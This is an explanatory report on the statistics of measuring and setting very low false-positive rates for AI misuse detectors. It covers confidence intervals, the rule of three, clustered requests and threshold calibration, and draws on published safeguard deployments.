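# Estimating very low false-positive rates of AI misuse detectors from limited benign data

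## What does a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand mean, and why would a misuse detector need it?

A misuse detector is a classifier that scores requests to a language model, or the model's responses, for harmfulness. Companies such as Anthropic and Google use these detectors to catch, for example, requests for help with biological weapons or computer intrusion. Nearly all traffic is harmless, or benign. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign requests that the detector flags. Providers want this rate to be very low, sometimes as low as one in ten thousand, or 0.01%. Estimating such a low rate is a rare-event problem, because a benign sample of ordinary size contains few false flags or none.

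Some detectors are separate language models trained or prompted to classify requests. Others are activation probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of the model they guard. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes of this kind at Google DeepMind. A probe takes very little extra computation, since the guarded model already produces the activations. Whatever its form, a detector gives each request a score and flags every request that scores above a threshold the provider chooses. The provider may then refuse the flagged request, pass it to a less capable model, queue it for human review or send it to a second, more accurate classifier.

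### Two overlapping curves

Plotted as a histogram, the scores of benign requests form one hill, and the scores of harmful requests form a second hill further to the right. The hills overlap at their edges because some benign requests look much like harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues point out that requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble common and valuable requests from people defending their own systems. The threshold is a vertical line. The share of the benign hill to its right is the FPR, and the share of the harmful hill to its right is the detection rate. Moving the line to the right lowers both. Each position of the line gives one pair of rates, called an operating point.

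The table below assumes that both hills are bell curves of the same width, with their centres five standard deviations apart. It also assumes that the detector handles 10 million benign requests and 100 harmful ones a day, so about one request in 100,000 is harmful. The threshold is in standard deviations above the benign average.

| Threshold | FPR | False flags a day | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Share of flags that are correct |
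|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 100,000 | almost 100 | 0.1% |
| 3.29 | 0.05% | 5,000 | 96 | 1.9% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 4.26 | 0.001% | 100 | 77 | 43% |

Real scores don't follow such a tidy curve. The far right tail of the benign score distribution determines the FPR, and that is where data are scarcest.

### Why small rates matter

An FPR of 1% would be respectable for many classifiers. Here it would bury about 100 correct flags under 100,000 false ones. The reason is the base rate, the rarity of harmful requests in the traffic as a whole. If a fraction *p* of requests is harmful, the detector catches a fraction *d* of those, and its FPR is *f*, then the share of flags that are correct is

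*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If one request in 100,000 is harmful (*p*) and the detector catches 90% of harmful requests (*d*), 8.3% of flags are correct at an FPR of 0.01%, and only 1.8% at an FPR of 0.05%. Improving the detection rate helps little. At an FPR of 0.01%, catching every harmful request would raise the share of correct flags from 8.3% to only 9.1%, while halving the FPR would raise it to about 15%. These figures depend heavily on *p*, which providers can only estimate. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, nearly half the flags at an FPR of 0.01% would be correct.

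A false flag interrupts a user's ordinary work. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes legitimate work that users saw blocked in 2026, including software development conversations, structural biology and teaching material on cybersecurity. False flags can also drive customers away. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a routing company, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

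Providers sometimes accept a high false-positive rate on purpose. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to block a band of requests that it knew were probably benign, so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band a "safety margin". In biology, the margin included almost every query. Two months later, a retrained classifier cut biology interventions by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The strategy continues, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, still presents strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards as the condition for offering Fable to everyone.

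Anthropic has defined false positives in two ways, which seem to treat the safety margin differently. In the biology announcement, it counted very low-risk requests inside the margin as false positives. Writing about Fable 5.1, it defined false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which seems to exclude anything the company blocks deliberately. The two definitions can give very different rates for the same detector. If the FPR is the share of benign requests flagged, a harmless question flagged inside the margin counts as a false positive, even if the provider meant to block it.

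### Requests, conversations and sessions

A rate also needs a unit. Different providers count single requests, exchanges (a request together with the model's reply), whole conversations or sessions, or users. If false flags were independent across requests, a session of *n* requests would contain at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a session of 50 requests, this probability is about 0.5% at an FPR of 0.01%, 2.5% at 0.05% and 39% at 1%. Someone who sends 600 requests in a month would have about a 6% chance of at least one false flag at an FPR of 0.01% and a 26% chance at 0.05%.

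Requests within a session are seldom independent, though. Fifty questions from a pharmacology student share a subject and a vocabulary, so their scores tend to rise together. This clustering doesn't change the average of one false flag per 200 such sessions, but it concentrates the flags on fewer people. In the extreme case, where a session's fifty requests are either all flagged or all passed, one session in ten thousand has fifty false flags and the rest have none.

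A rate published per session can be hard to interpret because the rate per request depends on how long the sessions are. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. If each session had 50 independent requests, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.1% of requests, and if sessions were shorter, the rate per request would be higher. The figure also includes harmful sessions, not just benign ones.

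Some detectors work on a unit smaller than the request. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that updates its score with every token (a word or piece of a word) of the model's reply, and the system cuts the reply off as soon as the score passes the threshold. The highest score therefore determines whether the exchange is flagged, and a long harmless reply has more chances to pass the threshold than a short one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by averaging its probe's output over neighbouring tokens, so that one spike does not flag the whole exchange.

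### What developers have published

These two Anthropic papers contain some of the few rates that a developer has measured on real traffic. Both concern classifiers that Anthropic trained on synthetic examples, which a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The first prototype was built to put resistance to attack ahead of almost everything else, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version with the same broad scope (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) refused about 1.74%.

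The well-known figure of 0.38% comes from a third version, which covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues ran it on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations and found that the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than without the classifiers, a difference of about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced the paper, described the increase as not statistically significant. The 19 extra refusals could be due to chance, because the unguarded model also refuses some conversations and both counts vary randomly. Suppose, for illustration, that the unguarded model refused 2% of conversations. Treating the two counts as independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be nearly 0.6 points, so the data would be consistent with anything from no increase to an increase of more than 0.9 points.

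Cunningham and colleagues tested the successor in a shadow deployment, running it on live traffic and recording its flags without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This is the flag rate for all the traffic, including any harmful queries, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, presents it as the refusal rate on harmless queries.

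The same summary describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two numbers measure different things. The first is an increase over an unguarded model, counted per conversation, for a detector concerned with chemical weapons. The second is the total share of queries flagged by a detector with a wider remit. Cunningham and colleagues give a fairer comparison: a system of the previous design, with a newly set threshold, refused 0.073% of production queries, so the final system's rate is about a third lower. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer queries, 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final system needed much less compute to run and resisted attacks better. Even the lowest of these rates is 3.6 times one in ten thousand.

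A detector that blocks nobody can tolerate a much higher false-positive rate. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess each of its own conversations after replying, partly to help human reviewers prioritize. At an FPR of 1%, a hundred times the one-in-ten-thousand target, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful. This rate is workable because the user already has the answer, and a false flag takes only some computation and perhaps a reviewer's time.

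### Why the first of two stages can be lax

The same principle keeps the successor system's compute use low. An activation probe monitors every exchange. When the probe's score passes a first threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier and bases its decision on a weighted average of the two outputs, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. In the shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, or one exchange in eighteen. That rate is acceptable because escalation only means running the larger classifier, which the user need not notice. Refusing the same share of traffic would be intolerable, since it would mean some 550,000 refusals a day on traffic of 10 million exchanges.

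The overall flag rate is the share of traffic escalated multiplied by the share of escalated traffic that the final decision flags. Dividing 0.05% by 5.5% gives 0.9%, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges that reached it. Multiplying the rates that the two stages show when each runs alone on ordinary traffic does not reliably predict the overall rate, because the second stage receives only exchanges the probe escalated, and whatever caused the probe's mistakes may well cause the larger classifier to make them too. A 5.5% stage and a 0.1% stage would together flag about one benign exchange in 18,000 if their mistakes were independent, but one in 1,000, the same as the 0.1% stage alone, if they made the same mistakes.

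A low first threshold also helps the system catch harmful exchanges, because the second classifier receives only what the probe escalates. In an earlier two-stage design, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks their testers had collected, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

Some cascades need a stricter first stage. Kramár and colleagues, for example, set two thresholds on the probe. The system passes requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one without further checks, and sends those in between to a language model, around 8% of cases in one configuration. The lower threshold can be set to send as many requests to the language model as the computing budget allows. The upper threshold must be as strict as that of a detector working alone, because its flags are final.

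### One expected flag in ten thousand

Every blocking system therefore has a threshold that must meet the strict rate, and the provider has to find out whether it does. The obvious test is to run the detector on benign requests and count the flags. If the true FPR is exactly 0.01%, a sample of 10,000 independent benign requests contains one false flag on average, but it contains none 37% of the time, exactly one 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. A sample of 5,000, the number of conversations behind the 0.38% figure, would contain none 61% of the time.

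A detector that misses the target can produce the same counts. If its FPR is 0.03%, three times the target, it has about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of 10,000 benign requests. At 0.02%, the chance is about one in seven. On traffic of 10 million requests a day, a detector with an FPR of 0.03% flags 2,000 more benign requests every day than one at 0.01%.

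## How many benign requests does it take to measure such a rate?

To show that an FPR is below 0.01%, a provider needs about 30,000 independent benign requests, and the detector must flag none of them. Estimating the rate to within 30% takes about 300,000 requests, and estimating it to within 10% takes nearly 4 million. These numbers reflect chance variation in the count of flags, and they rise, sometimes steeply, when many requests come from the same users or templates.

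### The count of flags

Suppose a detector with a fixed threshold scores *n* benign requests, and each has the same probability *f* of being flagged, whatever happens to the others. The number of flags *K* then follows the binomial distribution:

P(*K* = *k*) = C(*n*, *k*) *f*ᵏ (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* requests out of *n*. When *f* is tiny and *n* is large, the binomial is almost identical to the simpler Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the expected number of flags, λ = *nf*:

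P(*K* = *k*) ≈ e^(−λ) λᵏ / *k*!

For 10,000 requests at an FPR of 0.01%, the two distributions agree on the 37% chance of no flags to within 0.002 percentage points.

Under the Poisson form, how hard a rate is to measure depends only on the expected number of flags. Measuring a rate of 0.01% with 10,000 requests is as hard as measuring 1% with 100, because both samples produce one flag on average.

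### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the detector flags nothing. The true FPR could still be above zero, but a high FPR would make a clean sample unlikely. The usual upper bound is the FPR at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a detector flags none of *n* benign requests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its FPR is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. NIST (2015), the US standards institute, includes a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", in its list of publications on the rule. By this rule, 10,000 benign requests with no false positives put the FPR below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Getting the bound below 0.01% takes 29,956 such requests at 95% confidence, or about 46,000 at 99%.

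The 95% confidence level means that a detector whose true FPR is 0.01% or higher has at most a 5% chance of flagging none of 29,956 benign requests.

The test also often fails good detectors. A detector with an FPR of 0.005%, half the permitted rate, passes only 22% of the time, and one with an FPR of 0.001% still fails about one time in four. A provider can make good detectors less likely to fail by using a larger sample and allowing some flags. One flag in about 47,400 requests supports the same claim as none in 29,956, and so do 12 flags in about 194,000. With the 194,000-request sample, the detector with an FPR of 0.005% passes 82% of the time. The provider has to fix the sample size and the number of flags allowed in advance, because adding requests until the count looks acceptable gives a bad detector extra chances to pass.

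### An interval for any count

When the detector flags at least one request, the same reasoning gives a lower limit on the FPR as well as an upper one. For *k* flags in *n* requests, the upper limit of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is the FPR at which *k* or fewer flags would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit is the FPR at which *k* or more would have a 2.5% chance. Software computes the lower limit as the 2.5th percentile of Beta(*k*, *n* − *k* + 1) and the upper limit as the 97.5th percentile of Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k*).

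Three flags in 30,000 requests, for example, give an observed rate of 0.01% and an interval from 0.002% to 0.029%. If the true FPR were 0.029%, we would expect nearly nine flags, and only one sample in forty would have three or fewer.

If the detector flags none of *n* benign requests, the two-sided 95% interval for the FPR runs from zero to 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), or about 3.7/*n*. This upper limit is higher than the 3/*n* from the rule of three because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. The one-sided bound is enough to support a claim that the FPR is below some ceiling.

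### Why the textbook interval fails near zero

Introductory courses teach a different formula, based on the normal distribution. With *p* for the observed rate, it is

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If there are no flags, *p* is zero and the formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the FPR were known exactly. With one flag in 10,000 requests, it gives an interval from −0.010% to 0.030%, although a negative rate is impossible.

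Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often such intervals contain the true rate, which is called their coverage. A 95% interval should have coverage of about 95%. For a true rate of 0.5%, the textbook interval's coverage climbs to 94.5% at a sample size of 591, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because the interval's upper end after a single flag is about 2.96/*n*, which falls just below 0.5% at *n* = 592. From that size on, every sample with exactly one flag gives an interval that misses the true rate, and about 15% of samples have exactly one flag. For an FPR of 0.01%, the same drop comes at about 29,600 requests, very close to the sample size given by the rule of three.

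Many textbooks allow the formula once the expected count reaches five. Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still be as low as 87.5% under that condition. At an FPR of 0.01%, it takes 50,000 benign requests to expect five flags, and checking the condition requires already knowing the rate.

The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals do much better. The Wilson interval calculates the margin of error from each candidate rate instead of the observed rate used in the textbook formula, so the margin does not vanish when there are no flags. The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian method that starts from a Beta(½, ½) distribution over possible rates, updates it to Beta(*k* + ½, *n* − *k* + ½) and takes the middle 95%, with the lower limit set to zero if there are no flags. The table compares the methods for 10,000 requests, and its last column assumes a true FPR of 0.01%.

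| Interval | Upper limit after no flags | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook normal | 0% | 63% |
| Wilson | 0.038% | 92% |
| Jeffreys | 0.025% | 98% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.037% | 98% |

Both alternatives can miss the true rate too often when it is very low. The Wilson interval's coverage falls to about 84% when the expected number of flags is just under 0.18, because its lower limit after one flag is too high. This matters little to a provider that only wants to know whether the FPR is below a ceiling. The Jeffreys interval is a bigger problem for such a provider because its upper limit after no flags is too low. If the true FPR were slightly above 0.025%, 8% of samples of 10,000 would contain no flags, and all of their intervals would miss the true rate. Brown and colleagues correct this by replacing the upper limit after no flags with the Clopper–Pearson limit, 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*).

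They nevertheless call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative", since its coverage is often well above 95%. They recommend it only to people who need a guarantee that coverage never falls below the stated level. For samples larger than 40, they prefer the Agresti–Coull interval, which in effect adds two flags and two non-flags to the data and then applies the textbook formula. That advice suits moderate proportions, but after no flags in 10,000 requests, the Agresti–Coull upper limit is 0.046%, higher than the Clopper–Pearson one. A provider that promises a ceiling on its FPR also has good reason to want the Clopper–Pearson guarantee. By 100 flags the choice hardly matters, because the limits from the four methods in the table differ by about two flags at either end.

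### How precision grows with flags

The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so the relative standard error of an estimated FPR is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of flags. With 25 flags the standard error is 20% of the rate, and halving it to 10% takes 100 flags, which means four times as many requests.

The table gives two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals. Except in the two rows without flags, the observed rate is exactly 0.01%.

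| Benign requests | Flags | 95% interval for the FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 to 0.037% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0003% to 0.056% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0 to 0.012% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 0.002% to 0.029% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.0048% to 0.0184% |
| 300,000 | 30 | 0.0067% to 0.0143% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0081% to 0.0122% |
| 3,840,000 | 384 | 0.0090% to 0.0111% |

People who test fingerprint readers and face recognition have long had the same problem, because those systems must rarely match the wrong person. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) recommends the speech researcher George Doddington's rule of 30, a rule of thumb which requires at least 30 errors for 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one. At an FPR of 0.01%, it takes about 300,000 benign requests to get 30 false flags. The rule comes from the normal approximation, in which 90% of results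 lie within 1.645 standard errors of the true rate. With 30 errors, that margin is 1.645/√30, or about 30% of the rate. The exact 90% interval runs from 28% below the observed rate to 36% above it. An annex of the international standard for biometric testing, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 19795-1* (2006), covers both this rule and the rule of three.

For a margin of 10% at 95% confidence, the same formula gives (1.96/0.1)², or 384 flags, which takes about 3.8 million benign requests at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. A margin of 50% at 90% confidence takes 11 flags, or 110,000 requests. A busy service receives millions of requests a day, but someone has to check them to know which are benign.

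### What published test sets can show

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes for Gemini on 33,132 short benign prompts and 812 long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A detector with an FPR of 0.01% would flag about three of the short prompts. It would most likely flag none of the long prompts, and one flag would put the observed rate at 0.12%.

One of the probes has a reported FPR of 0.0% on the long prompts. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true FPR of up to about 0.37%, or 37 times one in ten thousand. The zero is also less impressive because the probe seldom flagged anything long, missing 88% of the long attacks.

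The short set can support firmer conclusions. When thresholds were chosen with less weight on missed attacks, the lowest FPR on this set was 0.04%, or about 13 flags, with a 95% interval of 0.02% to 0.07%. If the prompts are independent, this probe's FPR on such traffic is above 0.01%. Another probe scored 0.05%, but chance could easily produce that difference of a few flags. Because both probes scored the same prompts, the best comparison would count the prompts that only one of them flagged.

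Some of the other benign sets are much smaller. Kramár and colleagues also tested harmless conversations about cybersecurity that were written to resemble attacks. The reported false-positive rates on these are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests there were 61 conversations. Three probes flagged none of them at the thresholds that gave less weight to missed attacks. If there were 61, each of these zeros is compatible with an FPR of up to 4.8% on such conversations.

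For the probes, the paper's error bars show how much the test result would vary if the team trained another 100 versions of a probe and again picked the best on validation data. The test prompts are held fixed, so these bars do not measure the uncertainty that comes from the size of the test set. For the language model classifiers, the error bars do reflect the size of the test set, but they use the textbook variance formula, under which a set with no errors adds nothing to the stated uncertainty, however small the set is. This did not affect the classifier in question, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because it made some errors on every set.

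In *Constitution-Guided Watermarking*, Aremu, Poppi and Lukas (2026) test detectors that look for a hidden statistical signal in text generated by a language model. A false positive is a flagged text that lacks the signal. They set thresholds for a nominal FPR of 0.1% and tested each detector on 5,000 texts that they had not used to set them. For one detector they report an observed rate of 0.160%, with an exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval from 0.069% to 0.315%. The paper gives only percentages, but these figures match eight flags in 5,000. By the same arithmetic, the other detectors produced between four and nine flags. Every interval contains the nominal 0.1%, so the observed rates, which range from 0.08% to 0.18%, don't establish that the detectors differ in quality.

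At a nominal FPR of 1%, the same 5,000 texts give an estimate that is much more precise relative to its size. The detector that flagged eight texts at the stricter threshold flagged 53 at this one, or 1.06%, with an interval from 0.795% to 1.384%. This interval runs from 25% below the estimate to 31% above it, compared with 57% below to 97% above for the eight flags.

Aremu and colleagues call their intervals descriptive because they had already used results on the same texts to help choose the watermark settings. This kind of selection makes the chosen option look better than it is. If a provider tested 20 detectors, each with an FPR of exactly 0.01%, on separate samples of 29,956 requests, there would be a 64% chance that at least one detector flagged no requests. Choosing a threshold on the same data used to measure its FPR causes a similar bias.

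### Requests that come in groups

All these calculations assume independent requests. Mansfield and Wayman warn that the rules of 3 and 30 are too optimistic when one person supplies several samples, because ten samples from each of a hundred people carry less information than one from each of a thousand.

The loss can be calculated. Suppose each user contributes *m* requests, and the correlation between the flags of any two requests from the same user is ρ. One request's flag (1 if flagged, 0 if not) has variance *v* = *f*(1 − *f*). The total for one user has variance

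*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*v* = *mv*[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

If the requests were independent, it would be *mv*. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a term from survey sampling. Dividing the number of requests by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent requests that would give the same precision.

If 3,000 users send ten requests each and the correlation between requests from the same user is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 30,000 requests are equivalent to about 8,100 independent ones. If none is flagged, the rule of three gives an upper bound of roughly 0.037%, compared with 0.01% for 30,000 independent requests. To reach 0.01% with ten requests per user, the provider would need about 111,000 requests from 11,100 users. More requests from the original 3,000 users would not be enough, because at this correlation each user's requests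 count for at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent ones.

Repeated samples still have some value. Mansfield and Wayman compare two tests that take about the same effort: 200 volunteers making six attempts each, and 240 volunteers making one attempt each. By the formula above, the first test is more precise unless the correlation exceeds 0.8. They advise recruiting as many people as is practical and only then collecting several samples from each.

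When flags are rare, the correlation between two requests from the same user almost equals the probability that the detector flags one, given that it has flagged the other. A correlation of 0.3 therefore means that a user with one false flag has about a 30% chance of another on each further request.

This correlation is between flags, and it can be very different from the correlation between scores. If scores followed a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.3 between requests from the same user, then at a threshold with an FPR of 0.01%, a flag on one request would raise the chance of a flag on another to only about 0.4%, and the design effect for ten requests would be close to 1. But a bell curve may be a poor guide to the tail, where a few users with unusual subjects may account for most of the flags. A provider can only check this by looking at the flags, and a clean or nearly clean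 sample has too few.

Uneven use reduces the effective sample size further. In the formula, *m* becomes Σ*m*²/Σ*m*, an average that gives heavy users more weight. If 30 of the 3,000 users sent half of the 30,000 requests, about 500 each, and the correlation were still 0.3, the sample would be equivalent to fewer than 400 independent requests. Averaging the rate over users would limit the influence of the heaviest ones, but it would estimate a different quantity, since the FPR defined as a share of requests counts every request equally. A small random sample from very large traffic avoids much of the problem because it seldom contains many requests from one person.

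Near-duplicates are an extreme case. Many applications send a language model the same template thousands of times with small changes, and a detector will usually flag all the copies or none. If a benign set consists of 1,500 templates with 20 variants each, its 30,000 prompts may have an effective size of little more than 1,500. The long prompts of Kramár and colleagues may have a milder form of this problem. The team built them by adding code repositories before or after coding queries from the short test set, so if several prompts share a query or a repository, the effective size is below the nominal 812. Deleting near-duplicates brings the nominal size closer to the effective size, but it changes the rate being measured, because a template that makes up 2% of live traffic should make up 2% of the estimate. It is safer to keep the copies and treat each template as one group when calculating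 the uncertainty.

Biometric testers knowingly use dependent trials, because comparing every person with every other yields many comparisons from few people. According to the revision history in *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure login, a 2017 draft required at least 245 test subjects, including at least 123 different people. Those 245 subjects form 29,890 pairs, almost exactly the number of trials that the rule of three requires for a rate of 0.01%. But each subject appears in 244 of the pairs, so one unusual fingerprint could cause many errors. The draft also called for bootstrapping the false acceptance rate.

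### Resampling, and its failure at zero

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by treating the sample as the whole population. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the original, with replacement, calculates the rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these rates forms the 95% confidence interval. When the data are grouped by user, the program must draw whole users, each with all of their requests, to preserve the dependence between requests from the same user. Drawing single requests would lose this dependence and make the interval too narrow.

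Aremu and colleagues did this for detection rates after paraphrasing. Each of 100 source prompts had produced five paraphrased texts, and their program resampled the prompts, keeping each prompt's five texts together. One method detected 17.0% of the texts, with an interval from 12.8% to 21.4%. That interval is about 30% wider than the textbook interval for 500 independent texts, which implies a design effect of about 1.7.

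A bootstrap cannot produce a flag that the sample does not contain. If the detector flagged nothing, every resample has a false-positive rate of zero, and the interval runs from zero to zero. Resampling whole users or running more repetitions does not change this. With one flag in 10,000 requests, the bootstrap interval's upper limit is still too low, at 0.03%, compared with 0.056% for the Clopper–Pearson interval.

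A provider with grouped requests and no flags can instead apply the exact method to users. If 3,000 randomly chosen users contribute ten requests each and none has a flag, the rule of three implies that fewer than 0.1% of users would have at least one flag in ten requests. The FPR per request cannot exceed that share, so it is also below 0.1%, however strongly the flags are correlated. This bound is ten times weaker than the one from 30,000 independent requests. The intermediate figure of 0.037% requires a value for the correlation, which cannot be estimated from a sample without flags.

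## How is a threshold set for a target rate, and how certain is the result?

A provider can be 95% confident that a detector's FPR is below 0.01% if it sets the threshold at the highest of 30,000 benign scores, or at the fifth highest of 100,000. This works for any continuous score distribution, provided the requests are independent. The threshold is usually stricter than necessary, so the detector misses some harmful requests that it could have caught.

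When a provider chooses a threshold from a calibration set to reach a target FPR, it fixes the number of flags in that set, and the threshold's actual FPR varies from one calibration set to the next. This differs from measuring an existing threshold, where the FPR is fixed and the number of flags varies from sample to sample.

### From a rank to a rate

Suppose the provider scores *n* benign requests and takes the *k*-th largest score as the threshold. The detector flags only scores above the threshold, so it flags *k* − 1 of these requests. To find its FPR on benign traffic as a whole, replace each score with the share of benign traffic that scores higher. If the scores are independent and continuous, so that ties have no chance of occurring, these shares behave like *n* random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The threshold's true FPR is the *k*-th smallest of them. Statisticians call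 such ranked values order statistics, and this one has a known distribution:

FPR ~ Beta(*k*, *n* − *k* + 1), with mean *k*/(*n* + 1).

The shape of the score distribution has dropped out, so the result is the same for an activation probe and a large language model.

The formula shows why it is unreliable to simply pick the lowest threshold whose observed FPR is no higher than the target. With 10,000 benign requests and a target of 0.01%, this method allows one flag, so the threshold is the second-largest score. The expected FPR is then 0.02%, twice the target, and the true FPR has a 74% chance of exceeding the target. With 100,000 requests, that chance is still 58%.

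In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets from two overlapping bell curves. For each data set, they set the threshold so that the observed FPR was no higher than the 5% target. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the observed rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

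A provider could instead aim for an expected FPR of exactly 0.01% by setting the threshold at the highest of 9,999 benign scores. But the expected FPR is an average over possible calibration sets, and the provider has only one. The true FPR would exceed 0.01% for 37% of such sets and 0.03% for 5%.

### A guarantee with chosen confidence

For a stronger guarantee, let α be the target FPR and δ the acceptable risk of exceeding it. The threshold's FPR exceeds α only if fewer than *k* of the calibration scores fall in the top fraction α of benign traffic. The number that fall there is binomial, so

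P(FPR > α) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = 0 to *k* − 1.

The provider takes the largest *k* for which this probability is at most δ. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson calculation in reverse. Even the highest score (*k* = 1) meets the requirement only if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means *n* must be at least ln δ / ln(1 − α). For a target rate of 0.01% at 95% confidence, the minimum *n* is 29,956.

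Statistical tolerance limits come from industrial quality control. According to the encyclopedia entry *Wilks, S. S.*, the statistician Samuel Wilks invented them after Walter Shewhart asked for ways to make guarantees about mass-produced parts. An upper tolerance limit is a value set so that, with a stated confidence, at least a stated share of the population falls below it. The ISO standard *Statistical interpretation of data* includes a method that assumes only that the distribution is continuous.

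Tong and colleagues turned the same calculation into an algorithm they call "umbrella" because it works with any classifier that produces a score. The algorithm is a form of Neyman–Pearson classification, where the goal is to miss as few harmful cases as possible while keeping the FPR under a ceiling. At their default settings of a 5% ceiling and 95% confidence, it needs only 59 benign examples to set the threshold.

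The table applies the rule to an FPR ceiling of 0.01% at 95% confidence. The last column gives the detection rate at the expected FPR, using the two bell curves from the start of this report. For those curves, a threshold with an FPR of exactly 0.01% catches 90% of harmful requests.

| Benign requests | Threshold | Expected FPR | Middle 90% of possible FPRs | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
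| 30,000 | highest score | 0.0033% | 0.0002% to 0.0100% | 84% |
| 50,000 | 2nd highest | 0.0040% | 0.0007% to 0.0095% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 5th highest | 0.0050% | 0.0020% to 0.0092% | 87% |
| 300,000 | 21st highest | 0.0070% | 0.0047% to 0.0097% | 88% |
| 1,000,000 | 84th highest | 0.0084% | 0.0070% to 0.0100% | 89% |

With 100,000 requests, the expected FPR is half the target. The provider gets fewer false flags than it was willing to accept, but misses about three more harmful requests in every hundred. The loss is larger for weaker detectors: if the centres of the two curves were four standard deviations apart instead of five, the stricter threshold would lower detection from 61% to 54%.

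Some providers may also want to know that the threshold is not far too strict. The statistician Kirkpatrick published sample-size tables for this kind of requirement, where the share of the population inside the limits must be neither much above nor much below the target. By the same arithmetic as the rule of 30, keeping the FPR within about 30% of the target nine times in ten requires a *k* of 30, or 300,000 benign requests for a target of 0.01%.

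The rule assumes that the calibration scores are independent, and Tong and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation. If the five highest scores in a calibration set all come from copies of one template, the fifth highest gives little more protection than the highest.

### When there are fewer than 30,000 requests

With too few requests, the provider can still set the threshold at the highest score, but with less confidence. The chance that the true FPR is below 0.01% is 63% with 10,000 requests and 9.5% with 1,000. *Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) describes the same problem when the goal is to keep false negatives, rather than false positives, close to zero. When the target rate is far below one over the sample size, the umbrella algorithm can only use the most extreme observed score, and the confidence it provides shrinks towards zero.

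No rule for setting the threshold can solve the problem without further assumptions. Suppose that slightly more than 0.01% of benign requests come from an unusual group whose scores are far above all others. A sample of 10,000 has about a 37% chance of containing none of them, in which case the provider sees only ordinary scores and cannot tell how high the threshold must be. Adding a safety margin does not help, because the group's scores could lie above any margin chosen in advance. With 10,000 requests, any rule that always sets a finite threshold will therefore fail far more often than the permitted 5% for some score distributions.

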